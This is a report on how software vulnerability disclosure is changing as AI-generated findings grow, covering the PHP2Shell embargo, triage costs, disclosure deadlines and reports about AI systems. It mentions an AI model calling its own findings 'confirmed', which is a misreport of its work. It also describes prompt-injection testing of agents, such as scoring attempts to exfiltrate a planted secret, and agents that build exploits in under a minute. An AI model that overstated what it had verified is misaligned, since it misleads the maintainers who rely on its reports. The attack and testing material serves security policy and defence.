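Automated triage reduces the cost of checking reports without requiring more work from the finder. Suppose a filter costs $5 per report and removes 90 percent of the invalid reports, but also 5 percent of the valid ones. In the illustrative month with a 2 percent valid share, it would cut the cost per valid report from $10,000 to about $5,900. The filter might remove a larger share of valid reports from people who write poor English or describe an unusual flaw.

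AI models can't yet be trusted to make the final decision on vulnerability reports. When one of Anthropic's models scanned curl, its report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* records that Stenberg found the word amusing because the AI had done the confirming. PHP's team uses an OpenAI model to test claims and group reports with the same cause, but a person makes every decision and tries to reproduce each bug before replying. For now, the best arrangement seems to be to combine this kind of human review with reproducible proof for paid reports and an unpaid channel that accepts anything.

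None of these measures fixes flaws, so they do little about a large volume of valid reports. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026), who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, agrees with another developer that anyone who publishes a flaw should at least use their AI tools to write a patch as well. In *Patch the Planet*, OpenAI says it runs a programme in which security engineers check findings before they reach a project and then help to write and test the fixes.

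Athena, a coalition of two dozen companies, removes duplicate reports and groups the rest into batches for open-source developers. By June 2026 it had processed over 20,000 findings and produced more than 2,000 patches for 500 projects, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). Many of the findings may be duplicates or wrong, so those without patches are not necessarily a backlog. But a developer still has to review each patch, and a patch that breaks existing websites can do more damage than the flaw it fixes.

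### The PHP emergency of October 2026

The most serious test of the disclosure system in 2026 involved two PHP flaws nicknamed PHP2Shell. Under certain conditions, they let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) gives both a severity of 9.2 out of 10.

In 2024, a PHP developer saw the first signs of a flaw in PHP's memory management, which nearly every request to a website uses, but nobody knew how to exploit it. Each proposed repair risked breaking something else, and the security team, which made decisions by consensus, couldn't agree on one. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure" and attributes it to the decision process and a lack of people.

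AI-assisted research ended the delay. The security firm Calif, using an OpenAI model, reported on 11 August 2026 that attackers could exploit the flaw. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day, and the cloud security company Wiz followed on 24 August. PHP's developers then worked on the fixes full time, eventually including weekends. Nearly 100 vendors joined the embargo to prepare their own products.

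The embargo began to fail in its final week. On 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard, which supplies secured versions of open-source software, that something was coming in PHP, according to *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026). Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says the company found the flaw itself that night, using its own tools and a basic prompt to a leading AI model. It learned the full details the next day.

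On 20 October the two CVE numbers began to circulate online. The PHP team brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. Chainguard published fixed versions at 07:41 that morning, more than six hours before everyone else. Lorenc says other vendors had confirmed attacks. Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, replies that they had seen only people probing for the flaw, and that Chainguard acted without consulting the PHP team.

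Later evidence partly supports both sides. Decoy servers run by the security company OffSeq received their first suspicious request about 16 hours before the official patch and recorded attempts from nine addresses over the first two days (OffSeq, 2026, *PHP2Shell in the wild*). The decoys couldn't be exploited, so none of these attempts succeeded. But Amazon reported some exploitation before the embargo ended (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*). The attackers may have stolen the details or found the flaw themselves. So Chainguard may have been right that attacks had begun, even if the vendors' evidence at the time was weak.

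Krazit (2026) reports in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that many websites went offline as a precaution while their owners waited for the patches. According to Arghire (2026) in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, attack attempts increased soon after the release, but the feared wave of successful attacks had not arrived by late October. Some attacks did serious damage. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports targets in four countries, 24 compromised firewalls and a breach of a network linked to the US government.

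Whittaker concludes that coordinated disclosure worked because the largest hosting companies had fixes before most attackers had the details, though it also helped that the flaws happened to be hard to exploit. In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether the industry had overreacted. The low number of known break-ins can't settle this, since the emergency patching and closures may have kept it low.

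### OpenAI's plan for the next emergency

On the day of the PHP release, OpenAI proposed a process for critical flaws that affect many products at once. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes its five stages:

1. The software's developers, the researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix. They also use AI models to look for ways around the fix and for similar flaws.
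2. Affected organisations get early notice, so that a hosting company can test a defence or a distributor can adapt the fix for older versions.
3. The group informs governments.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, the developers tell more distributors and operators.
5. After the release, the group publishes guidance and helps operators install the fix.

An organisation's place in the queue depends on its role in protecting others, how long it needs to prepare and whether it can keep a secret. The software's developers make the final decision. The group would reconsider the timetable if the flaw leaked, if attackers exploited it, if a public patch revealed it, or if slow repairs increased the danger to users.

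OpenAI's earlier policy for flaws in other companies' software, *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), was much simpler than its new plan. It commits the company to checking its findings, reporting them privately and leaving the publication date open by default, though OpenAI kept the right to publish when, for example, this was in the public interest. The earlier policy covers a finder and the makers of one product, whereas the new plan covers a chain of suppliers and gives specific reasons for changing the date. Neither sets a deadline, and OpenAI is now asking others how long the private period should be.

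The plan addresses several problems from the PHP case, but it gives the group no way to stop a member from releasing a fix early, which was the most obvious problem. It could make a leak less likely because fewer people are told at the start, but distributors would have less time to prepare. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, Red Hat's Fox (2026) argues that disclosure still needs a process based on human judgement and trust, despite the speed of AI. The PHP case supports this, since the fixes depended on people in competing companies keeping a secret for weeks.

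### Can a 90-day deadline last?

A reported flaw carries different risks before and after its patch is released. Between the private report and the patch, the main danger is that an attacker finds the same flaw. Once the patch is out, attackers can study it to work out what it fixes while some systems have yet to install it.

AI has made the second period much more dangerous. In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain a library for web servers, posted a security fix publicly so that other developers could review it. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) reports that about ten minutes later, a server received requests testing for the same kind of flaw. These requests may not have been a response to the post, because automated scanners constantly test websites for this common type of flaw. But Madhavapeddy's own AI agent built a working attack in under a minute,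 and found related flaws when given only a rough idea of what to look for.

Madhavapeddy also cites a Google estimate that, among flaws that were exploited, the mean time between a patch and the first attack has fallen from about 63 days in 2018–19 to minus seven, so the first attack now comes before the patch on average. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can pull this average below zero, so it doesn't mean that attackers exploit most flaws before a patch is released.

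Fast attacks on patches are a reason to develop fixes in private and install them quickly, but they don't by themselves justify giving developers less time to write a fix. Rediscovery does, because an attacker is more likely to have found the flaw the longer the fix takes. If an attacker had a 1 percent chance of finding a flaw on any given day, the chance of having found it would be 26 percent after 30 days, 45 percent after 60 and 60 percent after 90. Two teams reported the main PHP flaw on the same day, Wiz followed within two weeks, and Chainguard found it in one night after a hint. These cases support shorter deadlines more strongly than the general claim that rediscovery is rising.

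But PHP's developers needed 71 days from Calif's report to the release. A 90-day deadline would have left them 19 days. A 60-day deadline, which Project Zero will adopt in February 2027, would have expired on 10 October, 11 days before the release. The 30-day limit that Anthropic will apply to critical bugs from January would have expired on 10 September. A stricter deadline might have made the developers work faster, and the earlier delay since 2024 shows that repairs can stall without one. However, they were already working around the clock near the end, and the repair affected software they didn't control.

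Two days after the October release, somebody published another flaw that let attackers run code on PHP servers, before a fix was available. The PHP project announced an update to fix it on 19 November, almost four weeks later (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*).

The 90-day deadline is therefore unlikely to remain the rule for every product. Thirty days is reasonable for a large company that can update its own servers. For a small open-source project whose code is in thousands of other products, finders should offer engineers or money along with a short deadline. If the fix still isn't ready, finders could publish ways to block the attack first and the details later. However, Chainguard's one-night discovery suggests that even a warning could help a capable attacker.

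### What carries over to reports about AI systems

The cost formula applies to reports about AI models and agents too, but much of what follows is inference from the software cases. Checking is likely to cost more per report, because one run can confirm a bug in ordinary code, while confirming a prompt injection may take hundreds. The runs can be cheap. At an illustrative 10 cents each, 300 would cost $30. The larger expense is paying someone to decide whether the result breaks a rule and whether it could harm anyone.

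A 2026 report about ChatGPT shows how hard that decision can be. Adam Uzonyi, an independent researcher, reported that ChatGPT had exposed other users' private information. According to *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026), OpenAI reopened the report, accepted it as a top-priority vulnerability and paid $2,000. Uzonyi describes the central difficulty as telling a hallucination from a breach. A model can invent a convincing name, address and medical history, and an outsider has no safe way to find out whether the person exists.

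Requiring reproducible proof would work badly for reports that an AI system has leaked private data, because the finder would have to extract more private data to produce the proof. The company can search its own records instead. Automated triage could help if it compared the reported details with real customer data under strict access controls, but a filter that judged reports only by their wording might reject a real leak as a hallucination.

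It is easier to prove that an agent can be hijacked. A company could give finders a test agent with a secret planted in its fake inbox. The finder would submit an attack, and software would run it 100 times and count how often the secret reached an outside address, much like the scoring in the Gray Swan contest. The company could then reject false reports with almost no effort. This method would not settle disputes about fairness, such as those about the hiring model.

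Valid reports could be a bigger problem for AI developers than invalid ones. Attacking agents like those Kurakin and colleagues built could generate working injections as long as someone paid for the computing, so developers would have to pay bounties for new kinds of attack instead of for each working injection. A long embargo on one injection also probably protects users less than an embargo on a software bug, because an attacker who can't find that injection can look for another.
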